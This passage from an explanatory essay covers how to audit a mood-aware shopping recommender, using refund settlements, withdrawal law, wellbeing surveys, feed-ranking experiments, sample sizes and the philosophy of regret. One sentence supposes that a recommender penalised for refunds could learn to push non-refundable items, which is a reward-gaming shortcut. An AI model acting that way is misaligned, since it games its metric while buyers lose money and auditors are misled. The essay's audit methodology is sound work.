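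The refunds depended on how little people had used Prime. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Prime Customers May Get up to $200 Automatically*, the first automatic payments went to eligible customers who had used no more than three benefits in a year, and a later claims round covered those who had used no more than ten. A revised order in September 2026 raised the limit to 20.

Low use is a sensible proxy for an unwanted subscription, but any cut-off is arbitrary, as the changing limit shows. Someone who joined by accident might still watch 25 films because they were paying for them anyway, while a subscriber who used free delivery only twice in a year might be glad to have it.

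Even an automatic refund reaches customers only if they accept it. Amazon's customers did not have to prove anything to get an automatic payment, but they had to cash a cheque or accept an electronic transfer, normally within 60 days. By September 2026 Amazon had issued over $845 million, according to the FTC. IBTimes UK's *Amazon $2.5B FTC Settlement*, citing court records, reports that customers had accepted only about $235.5 million, or 28%, by 9 September.

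Some of the remaining 72% may still have been waiting in people's accounts. Other customers may have reasonably suspected that the message was a scam. Very few can have turned down the money because they were happy with Prime. An auditor therefore can't treat an unclaimed refund as a sign of satisfaction.

### Fortnite

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million over unwanted purchases in the game. The FTC alleged that Epic charged players for items they didn't want, let children run up charges without their parents' permission, and locked some users out of content they had paid for after they disputed charges.

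Chargebacks, in which buyers ask their card company to reverse a payment, could reveal regret that a seller's refund page hides, but the lockouts discourage players from using them. A player with $300 worth of items in an account could lose far more by disputing a $10 charge than they would recover, so a sensible player would pay the $10. The threat of a lockout would then keep the chargeback rate low even when players regret their purchases. The settlement bans Epic from locking people out for disputing unauthorised charges.

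After the settlement, the FTC began emailing more than 37 million people who might be eligible for a refund. It made a first round of 629,344 payments in December 2024 and another 969,173 in June 2025 to people who had filed valid claims by February 2025. If no one was paid twice, that is about 1.6 million people, or 4.3% of those on the mailing list.

The figure will rise, because the FTC accepted claims until July 2025 and planned to pay more of them in 2026, but it still can't serve as a regret rate. The other 95.7% of the 37 million may include many people who never made an unwanted purchase. They will also include players who forgot a charge from years earlier, since the claim form covered purchases back to January 2017, and players who missed the email or decided that a few dollars weren't worth the trouble. Parents who never noticed a child's spending had no reason to look for a form.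 Some claimants may have been happy with their purchases until the FTC offered them money.

The 1.6 million payments show that a seller's own refund records can miss a great many complaints, though they can't show how many more there were.

### How long the law keeps the exit open

The law sets a minimum for how long some buyers can change their minds, and so for how long their regret can appear in the records. In the European Union, the Consumer Rights Directive gives people who buy online 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. The period starts when goods arrive or, for services and digital content, when the buyer agrees to the contract. If the seller fails to inform buyers of this right, they get up to 12 more months.

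Digital content is an important exception. A buyer of a film or a game item loses the right to withdraw once the download or stream begins, provided they expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that they would lose this right. Sellers can collect this consent with a tick-box at the checkout. A buyer who ticks it and starts the download at night can no longer withdraw the next morning, so *a* is zero unless the seller offers refunds voluntarily. Ongoing digital services, such as cloud storage, follow different rules, and the buyer may have to pay for the days they used.

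A free trial can use up the withdrawal period before the first payment. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a subscription to Sofatutor, a learning site, that began with a free month and then renewed at a price. It ruled that the customer can withdraw only once, at the start of the trial, provided the seller has clearly explained the later price. With a 30-day trial, the 14-day right to withdraw expires 16 days before the first charge, so a customer who remembers the subscription only when charged is too late to use it.

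A 2023 amendment, which EU countries had to apply from 19 June 2026, makes withdrawal easier. Sellers who make contracts through a website or app must provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function for as long as the right to withdraw lasts. The buyer identifies the contract, confirms the withdrawal and receives a dated acknowledgement. This should raise *c*, so withdrawal rates from before and after the change are not comparable. The amendment doesn't create new withdrawal rights, so it doesn't help buyers of the film or the game item. It also doesn't cover a subscriber who wants to leave in month five. Because the amendment is a directive, each country applies it through national law, and an auditor should check when that law took effect.

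US federal law gives buyers no general right to return an online purchase. The FTC's three-day cooling-off rule covers certain sales made at the buyer's home or at temporary premises, but not online shopping. For subscriptions, the main federal law is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires sellers to disclose the terms, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. The Act doesn't define "simple" as a number of clicks, so whether a particular cancellation process complies can be disputed.

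In October 2024 the FTC issued a more specific "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025. The FTC had not reissued it by that September, which the American Economic Liberties Project criticized in *Ferguson's FTC Lets Amazon Executives Off the Hook* (2025). The Amazon settlement contains similar terms, but they bind only Amazon. Some states go further than federal law. California, for example, requires companies that sign people up online to let them cancel online.

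Any new federal rule would need a fresh rulemaking, and an audit would have to account for its start date, as with the EU's change. The auditor needs to record which rules applied to each buyer on the day they might have cancelled or asked for a refund. Otherwise, French customers may seem to regret their purchases more than Texan customers do only because more of them could get their money back.

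### Comparing policies under the same exit rules

A randomised comparison can survive a difficult exit if both groups face the same one. Suppose that among 100,000 low-mood users under the state-blind policy, 4,000 subscribe to the sleep sounds and 400 want out. Under the mood-aware policy, 7,000 subscribe and 2,500 want out. With the percentages from the earlier example, the company would record these cancellations:

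| Exit rules | State-blind | Mood-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Easy exit for both (*c* = 80%) | 173 | 1,080 |
| Hard exit for both (*c* = 30%) | 65 | 405 |
| Easy exit for state-blind, very hard for mood-aware (*c* = 10%) | 173 | 135 |

When both groups have the same exit, the mood-aware policy leads to just over six times as many cancellations, whether leaving is easy or hard, although the difficult exit hides most of the regret. In the last row, where the exits differ, the mood-aware policy has fewer cancellations. This could happen even if the company didn't intend to mislead the auditor, for example if it tested the mood-aware policy only in its newest app, where the cancel button was harder to find.

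Completion rates can differ even when the cancellation screens are identical, because the mood-aware policy also changes who subscribes. It may attract people whose low moods last for weeks and who find any form exhausting. If only 15% of the 2,100 additional people who want to cancel complete an easy exit, the company will record 343 cancellations instead of 1,080. The comparison would still point in the right direction but greatly understate the harm.

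An auditor should try cancelling a subscription and record the number of screens, clicks and save offers, and whether cancelling requires a phone call. The company's logs can show how many people opened the billing page, started to cancel and finished. A large gap between the number who started and the number who finished is a bad sign, particularly if it is wider in the mood-aware group. The logs can't identify people who wanted to cancel but never looked for the cancellation page.

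To reach those people, the auditor could ask the company to send a random sample of subscribers from both groups a message with the price and a one-click way to cancel. If this raised *n* to 90% and *c* to 95% among the subscribers in the "after" column, with the other figures unchanged, recorded cancellations would rise from 32 to 154 per 1,000. Some of the increase could come from people who cancel on impulse and later miss the service, so the auditor should check how many resubscribe. People's mood when the message arrives also affects whether they cancel, just as Chinese buyers' cancellations of health insurance seemed to vary with the smog.

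Chargebacks, complaints and unused subscriptions can reveal some of what cancellations miss. Users can complain without the seller's permission, but doing so takes energy. Unused subscriptions are the most useful of these signals for people who have forgotten the charge or are too tired to act, because the user doesn't have to do anything. The auditor can count the months in which people paid and used nothing, then compare the counts for the two groups. This will miss people who use the subscription regularly but wish they didn't.

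The auditor should count people who gave at least one of these signals rather than add the counts together, because one angry customer can complain, dispute the charge and cancel. The auditor should also publish the count for each signal.

A low refund rate is uninformative when refunds are impossible. If a game sells 50,000 costumes on a no-refunds basis, *a* is zero and the company will record no refunds, however many buyers regret the purchase. The auditor should leave the refund rate for such goods blank instead of entering a zero, and ask buyers whether they are happy with what they bought.

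A company can lower its overall refund rate by changing what it sells. Suppose buyers return 20% of blankets and can't return game costumes. If costumes grow from a tenth of sales to half, the overall refund rate falls from 18% to 10%, even if nobody likes their purchases any better. A recommender that loses reward for each refund could learn to make this change by itself, recommending costumes because buyers can't return them.

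## Follow-up measures of wellbeing

A wellbeing questionnaire could detect that a subscription has left someone worse off, even if they never found the cancel button. People only have to report how they feel, without undoing the purchase, blaming the app or even remembering what it showed them. Their present mood, which is a nuisance in a regret survey, is part of what the auditor wants to measure here.

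The drawback of measuring wellbeing is that people's feelings depend mostly on things other than a shopping app, such as health, work and family. Any effect of the app will therefore be small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Researchers express such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.05 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

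### What each questionnaire can detect

Five kinds of questionnaire are common. They differ mainly in the period they cover.

| Instrument | Example | Period covered | Best use in a mood audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary prompts sent to a phone | How happy do you feel right now, from 1 to 10? | The present moment | The morning after a recommendation, and the next few days |
| Short affect scales | How much of the past four weeks did you feel anxious? | A day to a month, depending on the wording | Days to weeks later |
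| WHO-5 index | "I have felt calm and relaxed" | Two weeks | From two weeks after the policy starts |
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life as a whole? | No fixed period | After months of exposure |
| Depression screening, such as the PHQ-9 | How often have you had little interest or pleasure in doing things? | Two weeks | At the start, to identify vulnerable users, and again weeks or months later |

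Momentary prompts don't rely on memory. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and texted participants during the experiment to ask about their happiness, main emotion and loneliness. A single answer is very noisy because it may depend on a passing event, such as a late bus, so researchers average several.

Short affect scales measure a few named feelings. The best known is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule of 1988, in which people rate 20 words such as "enthusiastic" and "upset". *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) used only three questions, about how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. An auditor should report each feeling as well as the average. Buying a blanket could make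 someone happier but also more anxious about money, and the two changes would partly cancel out in the average.

The WHO-5, a World Health Organization index, has five statements about feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. In the standard version, people choose one of six answers for each, from "at no time" to "all of the time", and researchers convert the total to a score from 0 to 100. All five statements are positive, so someone who worries about a bill but sleeps well and enjoys their days might score normally.

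Answers about life satisfaction change slowly. They would suit an audit of a recommender suspected of causing lasting debt, but one $60 purchase is very unlikely to affect them.

The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression and gives a score from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more usually warrants a proper assessment, though it isn't a diagnosis. Most people score near the bottom, so the scale is poor at detecting slightly lower mood among healthy users. An auditor could instead count how many users reach 10, but would need about 14,700 people in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 11%. The last question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, so anyone who includes it needs someone ready to respond to the answers.

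The period a questionnaire asks about has to match the delay between the purchase and the follow-up. Suppose a user buys a blanket on a Monday and a week later fills in the WHO-5, which asks about the past two weeks. Half of that period came before the purchase. If the blanket lowered their wellbeing by 0.2 SD from that Monday on, and they average over the whole period, their score will fall by only 0.1 SD.

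Asking too late also mixes time off the platform with time back on it. In the 2025 experiment, participants got their accounts back on 4 November 2020 and could answer the final survey until 18 November. Someone who answered on the last day was describing two weeks without Facebook and two weeks with it.

### Why targeted users seem to recover

People who score at an extreme tend to score closer to average when researchers measure them again. This regression to the mean makes before-and-after comparisons useless for an audit of mood targeting, because the app targets people when their mood is low.

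The size of the effect depends on the test-retest correlation *r*, which describes how closely people's later scores follow their earlier ones. If scores have the same average and spread on both occasions, and nothing else happens,

expected later score = *r* × first score

with both scores in SD from the average. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the app targets users who are 1.5 SD below average. A month later they will be 0.75 SD below average, even if the app has done nothing to them. If its recommendations cost them 0.2 SD, they will be 0.95 SD below. What the auditor concludes then depends entirely on the comparison:

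| Comparison | Scores | Apparent effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted users before and after | −1.5, then −0.95 | A gain of 0.55 |
| Targeted users and the average user, a month later | −0.95 and 0 | A loss of 0.95 |
| Targeted users and equally low users under the state-blind policy, a month later | −0.95 and −0.75 | A loss of 0.2 |

Only the last row supports the right conclusion, although the numbers in the first row are also correct. A company could publish the first row in good faith as evidence that its app supports people through difficult times.

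Comparing targeted users with equally low users whom the app didn't target isn't a reliable substitute for randomisation. Suppose the app mostly targets people who are often low, with a personal average of −1, while the matched users have a personal average of 0 and were having a bad night. Both groups start at −1.5. If each person moves halfway back to their own average, the first group will reach −1.25 and the second −0.75. The gap of 0.5 would look like serious harm from the app, but it would come entirely from the difference in personal averages.

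Even randomised groups can start out slightly different by chance. In the 2025 Facebook experiment, the people who had to stay away longer began with worse emotional states than the comparison group. Suppose one group starts 0.06 SD lower, the correlation *r* between starting and final scores is 0.5, and the treatment does nothing. That group should end up 0.03 SD lower. An auditor who compares only the final scores will find a harm of 0.03 SD, and one who compares each group's change will find a benefit of 0.03 SD. Errors of this size matter because the effects in this field are not much bigger. Allcott and colleagues avoided both errors by including the starting score in the regression, which uses the data to estimate how much of the gap should remain.

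### Six months of altered feeds

The closest thing to a wellbeing audit of recommenders is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition among researchers to design better social media feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit during the 2024 US election campaign and its aftermath. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts a site was about to show, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed them in a new order, so the researchers didn't need the platforms' cooperation.

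Two of the rankings moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. Of the remaining two, one added posts likely to appeal to both parties and the other added news from reliable outlets. The control group's posts also passed through the server, unchanged, so that every feed had the same half-second delay and participants could not use it to tell which group they were in.

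The experiment ran for six months and had a final sample of 9,386 people. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the plan the team registered before the experiment began, lists mental health first among ten primary outcomes. The team measured it with the five WHO-5 statements but offered five answer options instead of the standard six. The change doesn't affect comparisons between the groups, but it rules out comparing the scores with published WHO-5 averages.

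Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing. The estimate across all five rankings was −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.040 to +0.034, so an average harm of more than 0.04 SD is unlikely. If WHO-5 scores had an SD of 20 points on the 100-point scale, 0.04 SD would be 0.8 points. The estimates for individual rankings are less precise, and their intervals include harms of up to 0.04 to 0.07 SD, depending on the ranking.

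This estimate is very precise, but an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a ranking lowered the wellbeing of 2% of users by 1.5 SD and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.03 SD, well inside the interval.

Participants also had little exposure to the experimental feeds. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, where they spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined. Just over half of them said that they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, and most of that time must have been on feeds the experiment didn't change. None of the five rankings responded to mood, either. A null result for well-meant rankings in a desktop browser is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a policy that targets low moods on a phone.

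Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 SD, with an interval from about −0.06 to −0.01. Most of the fall came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the rankings needed more user testing, or that news about the other party is depressing.

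This measure changed and the WHO-5 did not, which isn't surprising, because a question about the last fortnight's experiences on Facebook is much more directly related to the cause than a question about waking up rested. An auditor of a shopping app could include similar questions, such as whether the app had led users to spend more than they meant to. If those answers got worse and wellbeing didn't, the auditor would know that the policy had done something users disliked, but not that it had reduced their wellbeing.

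The team also tried to measure short-lived feelings by placing a survey question in people's feeds about once a week. One question was whether reading the site that day had made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. None of the in-feed questions showed a significant effect, but they are much weaker evidence than the WHO-5 result. The question about anger and sadness drew only 2,297 answers in the whole experiment. The estimate appears to be in points on the five-point answer scale. If so, its margin of error is more than half a point in either direction. Even a fairly large effect on daily feelings could have gone undetected.

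### What leaving Facebook does for people

To judge whether 0.04 SD is large, we can compare it with the effect of giving up a platform completely. The 2020 study found that leaving Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections improved an index of wellbeing by about 0.09 SD. The text-message answers also improved, but not by enough to rule out chance.

In the much larger 2025 study, Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Because everyone had joined a study about leaving social media, it was less likely that one group would report feeling better just because the researchers seemed to expect it.

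Five more weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 SD, which was significant on its own (*p* = 0.016) but not after Allcott and colleagues corrected for testing 61 outcomes. Auditors who measure many outcomes need a similar correction. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

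In the original units, the average improvement was equivalent to about 4 in 100 people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%. (The paper gives these two percentages in the wrong order.)

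If removing a whole platform for five weeks changes the average user's feelings by about 0.05 SD, changing how one app ranks its items will probably change them by less. So the null result of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is unsurprising, and an audit designed to detect an effect of 0.1 SD will most likely find nothing, whether or not the recommender does harm.

This yardstick may be too pessimistic. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent essentially all of it that way. The experiment therefore compared those platforms with whatever people used instead, which may have had similar effects. Shopping apps can also cost people money, which feeds mostly don't.

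Averages over all users may also understate the effect on those who matter most to a mood audit. In the 2020 study, people who felt worse at the start benefited more from leaving Facebook, but the much larger 2025 study found no significant difference of this kind. It did find an improvement of 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

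### How many people an audit needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

| Effect (*d*) | People per group | An effect of about this size |
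|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 215 | The average psychological intervention |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | Leaving Facebook, in the 2020 study |
| 0.06 | 4,360 | Leaving Facebook, in the 2025 study |
| 0.04 | 9,800 | Leaving Instagram |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | A plausible effect of changing a ranking |

These are people who answer the final questionnaire, not people who sign up. By comparison, the regret survey in the earlier example needed about 1,700 per group.

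A baseline questionnaire reduces the number of participants needed. Including the starting score in the regression multiplies that number by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between starting and follow-up scores. With *r* = 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 13,100 people per group instead of 17,400. Comparing each person's change in score is less efficient because it multiplies the number by 2(1 − *r*), so the baseline questionnaire would save nothing at *r* = 0.5.

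With a standard error of 0.019, Stray and colleagues' experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.053 SD. If the rankings had lowered wellbeing by 0.03 SD, the experiment would have had only about a one in three chance of finding a significant result.

Outsiders would struggle to do much better. The team spent over $400,000 on recruitment, or roughly $43 per person in the final sample, and about 40% of that sample answered the last survey. At the same rates, getting 17,400 answers in each of two groups would require 87,000 participants and about $3.7 million. The team also had to screen more than 250,000 people to find its 9,386 participants, and reported that it had more or less saturated the American market-research industry for a few weeks. An audit with 87,000 participants would have to screen over 2 million people.

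Recruiting participants is far easier with a platform's help. Meta put invitations to the 2025 study at the top of users' feeds and reached 10.6 million people on Facebook alone. Fewer than 1% of them ended up in the experiment, so the participants were still an unusual group, though a large one.

### People who stop answering

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The survey just before the election received 5,700 responses, and the last one, in January 2025, received 3,739. The upper limit in the registered plan was 12,000.

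Some of this dropout was avoidable. Participants were to receive $5 for each of two later surveys, months after signing up, and many emailed to ask when they would be paid. Stray and colleagues think confusion about payment may have led people to remove the extension, and they would now send monthly reminders. In the 2025 Facebook and Instagram study, which paid at least $20 for the final survey and lasted about two months, only 10% and 13% of participants dropped out.

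If the policy influences who stays, the estimate can be biased, whereas losing people at random only makes it less precise. Suppose 20 in every 100 low-mood users are miserable a month later under the state-blind policy and 30 in 100 under the mood-aware one. Suppose also that miserable people answer the questionnaire 30% of the time and everyone else 60% of the time.

| Per 100 users | State-blind | Mood-aware |
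|---|---|---|
| Miserable | 20 | 30 |
| Miserable people who answer | 6 | 9 |
| Other people who answer | 48 | 42 |
| Response rate | 54% | 51% |
| Miserable, as a share of answers | 11% | 18% |

The true difference is 10 percentage points, but the difference among people who responded is only about 6.5. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap between response rates of 54% and 51% could easily be due to chance. The auditor would report no sign of unequal dropout and understate the harm by about a third.

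Stray and colleagues checked for unequal dropout and found that treated and control participants completed later surveys at almost identical rates. They also checked whether the kinds of people who normally complete surveys did so equally often in both groups, taking account of gender, race, education, party, income, social media use and polarisation, but not of how people had felt at the start. Leaving that out was reasonable in a study of polarisation, but a mood audit should check the baseline wellbeing score first.

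In the 2025 study, people who had to leave the platform for longer were about two percentage points more likely to finish the study. If 90% of one group answers and 88% of the other, the extra respondents make up about 2.2% of the first group's answers. Even if they were one SD happier than everyone else, they would raise the group's average by only 0.022 SD. This could account for about a third of the Facebook effect of 0.060. Allcott and colleagues think a substantial distortion is unlikely.

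Survey fatigue makes dropout worse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, an earlier plan for the study, says that the team could not measure everything it wanted because people will answer only a limited number of questions. When the last survey opened, 5,294 people still had the extension, and at least 1,555 of them didn't answer. The extension kept recording what they did, which is an advantage of logs over questionnaires.

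An auditor can send people fewer momentary prompts and lose little statistical power. Suppose that any two of a person's answers correlate at 0.3. For an effect that shifts every answer equally, averaging ten answers from each person cuts the number of people needed by 63% compared with asking once, and averaging 40 cuts it by 68%. The last 30 prompts add little and are the most likely to make people give up or tap the same number each time.

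### One purchase or months of exposure

A wellbeing questionnaire is a poor way to judge a single recommendation. In the earlier example, the mood-aware policy led to 30 more blanket purchases per 1,000 low-mood users than the state-blind policy. Suppose each extra purchase lowers the buyer's wellbeing by 0.2 SD, a large effect for one blanket. Average wellbeing across all 1,000 users then falls by 0.006 SD, and by the formula the auditor would need about 436,000 people per group to detect it.

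The wellbeing comparison has to include everyone the app randomised, whether or not they bought anything. Surveying only buyers could bias it, because the mood-aware policy has more buyers, and different ones. If the extra 30 were unhappier to begin with, buyers under that policy would report lower wellbeing even if the blanket had done them good. Including everyone avoids this problem but makes the average effect smaller, since the policy affects only a few of the people surveyed.

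The questionnaire is more likely to detect harm when users are exposed repeatedly. Suppose a user has 20 low evenings in six months and the policy adds a 3% chance of an extra purchase on each, for an average of 0.6 extra purchases per user. If every purchase did lasting harm of 0.2 SD and the harm added up, average wellbeing would fall by 0.12 SD, and about 1,100 people per group would be enough to detect it. But most of the harm would probably fade well before the six months ended, since being $60 short is a problem for a week or two. The required sample is therefore between 1,100 and several hundred thousand people per group, depending on how long the harm lasts.

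The app can measure this accumulated effect only if it keeps each user on the same policy for the whole period. If it randomises users afresh every evening, by spring they will all have had about the same mixture of both policies, and their questionnaires will show no difference between the policies, however harmful one of them is.

Randomising each evening suits momentary prompts because the auditor can compare each person's mood on mornings after the mood-aware policy with their mood on mornings after the state-blind one, which removes lasting differences between people. But this design can detect only effects that appear quickly and fade before the next low evening. A parcel that arrives three days later, or a card bill at the end of the month, may affect the person's mood on a morning after the other policy.

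Even in a long experiment with stable groups, a fall in wellbeing would show only that the mood-aware policy as a whole had left people worse off, not whether the cause was the blanket, the sleep-sounds subscription or the late nights spent scrolling. The auditor could randomise some of these separately, for example by turning off mood-based recommendations for subscriptions in a third group. Each extra group needs as many people as each of the first two, so this is realistic only for a company with millions of users.

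## Regret without harm, and harm without regret

Regret surveys need far fewer people than wellbeing studies, so an auditor on a limited budget will be tempted to measure regret and treat it as harm. The reasoning would go like this:

1. The user regrets accepting the recommendation.
2. The user's later judgement is more authoritative than their earlier one.
3. So the recommendation left the user worse off.
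4. The recommendation depended on the user's mood, so it exploited them.

This reasoning gives the right answer for most of the extra blanket buyers in the bad ending. In other cases it gives the wrong one, and people can also be worse off without regretting anything.

The first statement is ambiguous because "regret" has more than one meaning. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, uses the word for an overall wish not to have done something. But people also say they regret a choice when they only see a drawback to it. Someone may regret spending $60 and still, on balance, prefer having the blanket. The survey question about going back to that evening measures the overall wish.

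### Does the later judgement outrank the earlier one?

A buyer who regrets the blanket has slept under it, has seen their bank balance and is probably no longer in a low mood. These are good reasons to trust this buyer's later judgement, but a general rule of trusting later judgements over earlier ones is much harder to defend.

The philosopher Harman examines a rule called Reflection for Desires. Under this rule, people who reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and who won't be in a worse position to judge by then, should have that preference now. A similar rule for beliefs is attractive because the truth stays the same, so it makes sense to defer to a better-informed future self. But what is reasonable to want can change even when nobody learns anything new.

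Harman gives the example of a 14-year-old girl who is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Her gladness will be reasonable, but it doesn't show that she chose well, because her life would have gone much better if she had waited. Before she conceives, there is no child to love, so she can't yet have that reason for preferring to be a mother.

A teenager who has a child will be glad she did, but if she waits and has a child in her twenties, she will be glad about that too. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't solve the problem. Harman describes Mary, a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would be more intensely glad than if she had prudently decided against it.

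Users can also become attached to what a recommender shows them. Suppose a classified-ads app shows a puppy to a lonely user who is behind on the rent. Six months later, vet bills have put the user further into debt, but they would never part with the dog. The dog may be worth the debt, or the user may be worse off overall, but they would give the same answer to a regret survey in either case.

Harman still thinks later gladness is usually good evidence that a choice was good, because people are usually glad of good choices. The evidence is weaker if the gladness is unreasonable, depends on misleading information, comes from love for someone, or comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Few people love household goods the way they love a pet or a partner, so an auditor can trust regret surveys more for household goods than for pets or dating.

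Harman leaves open whether someone can reasonably regret the best choice. An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Harman discusses for another purpose, looks like such a case. A patient can have a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday, and sensibly chooses Sunday. On Sunday morning they wish they had chosen Saturday, because the pain would already be over.

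People can regret a purchase that benefited them if they are still paying for it after the pleasure has ended. Suppose a user books a $600 weekend away on credit, and the enjoyment is worth $900 to them. Two months later they still owe $400. They may now wish they hadn't gone, although they gained $300 overall. An auditor who surveys them at that point will record a regret.

Shemmer argues in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that a person's future reasons sometimes have authority over what they should do now. If that is right, an auditor can't assume that a user's later judgement is better, and needs evidence that the user knew more or was in a more typical state when making it.

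### Regret that doesn't show harm

Sound choices can turn out badly. Suppose the app sells 100 low-mood users a $60 ticket to an outdoor concert, each on a different evening. The concert is worth $100 to a user if the weather is dry, which has an 80% chance, and nothing if it rains. On average, 20 users will get wet and wish they had stayed at home. Each of them loses $60, but the 100 users together gain $2,000. If all the tickets were for the same evening, the auditor would find either no regrets or 100, depending on the weather.

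Guilt about a harmless comfort is another common source of regret. Suppose the app recommends a comedy on a bad evening, and the user watches it for two hours instead of doing their tax return. They feel guilty the next morning, and the auditor is more likely to record regret if they ask before the guilt fades. Under the state-blind policy, the user would have spent the same two hours reading upsetting news, and the tax return would still be unfinished.

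An auditor shouldn't ignore a user's guilt, because it is unpleasant in itself and may reflect something the user cares about. If watching a comedy one evening made the user miss a tax deadline, it cost them money. It helps to ask what they would otherwise have done with the evening and whether anything went wrong as a result of watching.

Someone who is depressed may regret almost everything. Suppose 100 depressed users each make one extra purchase under the mood-aware policy and 50 of them regret it. The auditor could ask them about purchases they made elsewhere without a recommendation. If they regret half of those too, their regret probably reflects the depression more than the app. If they regret only a fifth, the recommended purchases look worse than the others.

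A depressed user's later judgement may be no better than their earlier one, so the second step of the argument is weak here. But discarding every answer from depressed users would be a serious mistake, because a recommender that exploited only depressed people would then pass the audit.

### From harm to exploitation

The last step of the argument leaves out what would have happened under the state-blind policy. Suppose that policy would have led a user to take out a payday loan that cost them $80. Under the mood-aware policy, they instead buy a blanket for $35 more than it is worth to them. They regret the blanket and would have been better off with no recommendation, but using the mood signal saved them $45 compared with the loan. The company should still answer for both bad recommendations, although detecting the user's mood did not make them bad.

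### Harm that nobody regrets

People can't regret a loss they don't know about, as with the simulated customer who overpaid for a dishwasher. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, a philosophy paper, points out that a desire can be satisfied without the person knowing it. A desire can also be frustrated without the person knowing. Suppose the app charges low-mood users $75 for a blanket that everyone else gets for $60. If those buyers love the blanket, keep it and never learn about the lower price, they each lose $15 without regretting it.

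These buyers have $15 less to spend on other things they would have enjoyed, so they are probably slightly worse off even on the view that only feelings matter. The auditor can find this loss by comparing prices in the order data, without asking anyone how they feel.

Another kind of unregretted harm involves adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have. The standard discussion is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose an app fills a lonely user's low evenings with solo entertainment and stops showing them local events. A year later, the user rarely goes out and no longer wants to. They don't regret any of the recommendations and may report being satisfied with their life.

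There is a good objection to overriding what such people report. An auditor who thinks everyone should go out more could dismiss any number of contented people as victims of adaptation. Harman cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who criticises people for treating deaf people's contentment with their lives as sour grapes. Harman also thinks that their preference is reasonable, but denies that it shows that being deaf is as good as hearing. (Harman believes it is worse, which is controversial.)

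For the user who stays at home, the best evidence of harm is what they wanted before the app could influence them. If they joined hoping to meet people, and similar users under the state-blind policy did meet people, there is a reasonable case that the mood-aware policy harmed them. The case is weak if they had always liked quiet evenings.

A recommendation can also change the standard by which the user later judges it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes people who must decide whether to become vampires. Their friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but those friends now have a vampire's tastes. Paul argues that when an experience is impossible to imagine beforehand and changes what people care about, they can't choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining how much they would like it.

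Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that people can imagine pregnancy and parenthood, which others have offered as examples of transformative experiences. Even if they couldn't, Harman argues, a woman could still decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what other people tell her about the value of these experiences. Harman then considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking about how glad they are that their own children exist.

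A regret survey also relies on people's own judgements. If a recommendation has changed people's standards, a larger survey will only collect more judgements made by the new standards. Suppose a video app responds to low moods by recommending a speaker who teaches that needing friends is a weakness. After a few months, a viewer has dropped their friends and is proud of it. The viewer reports no regret, though they would once have been horrified.

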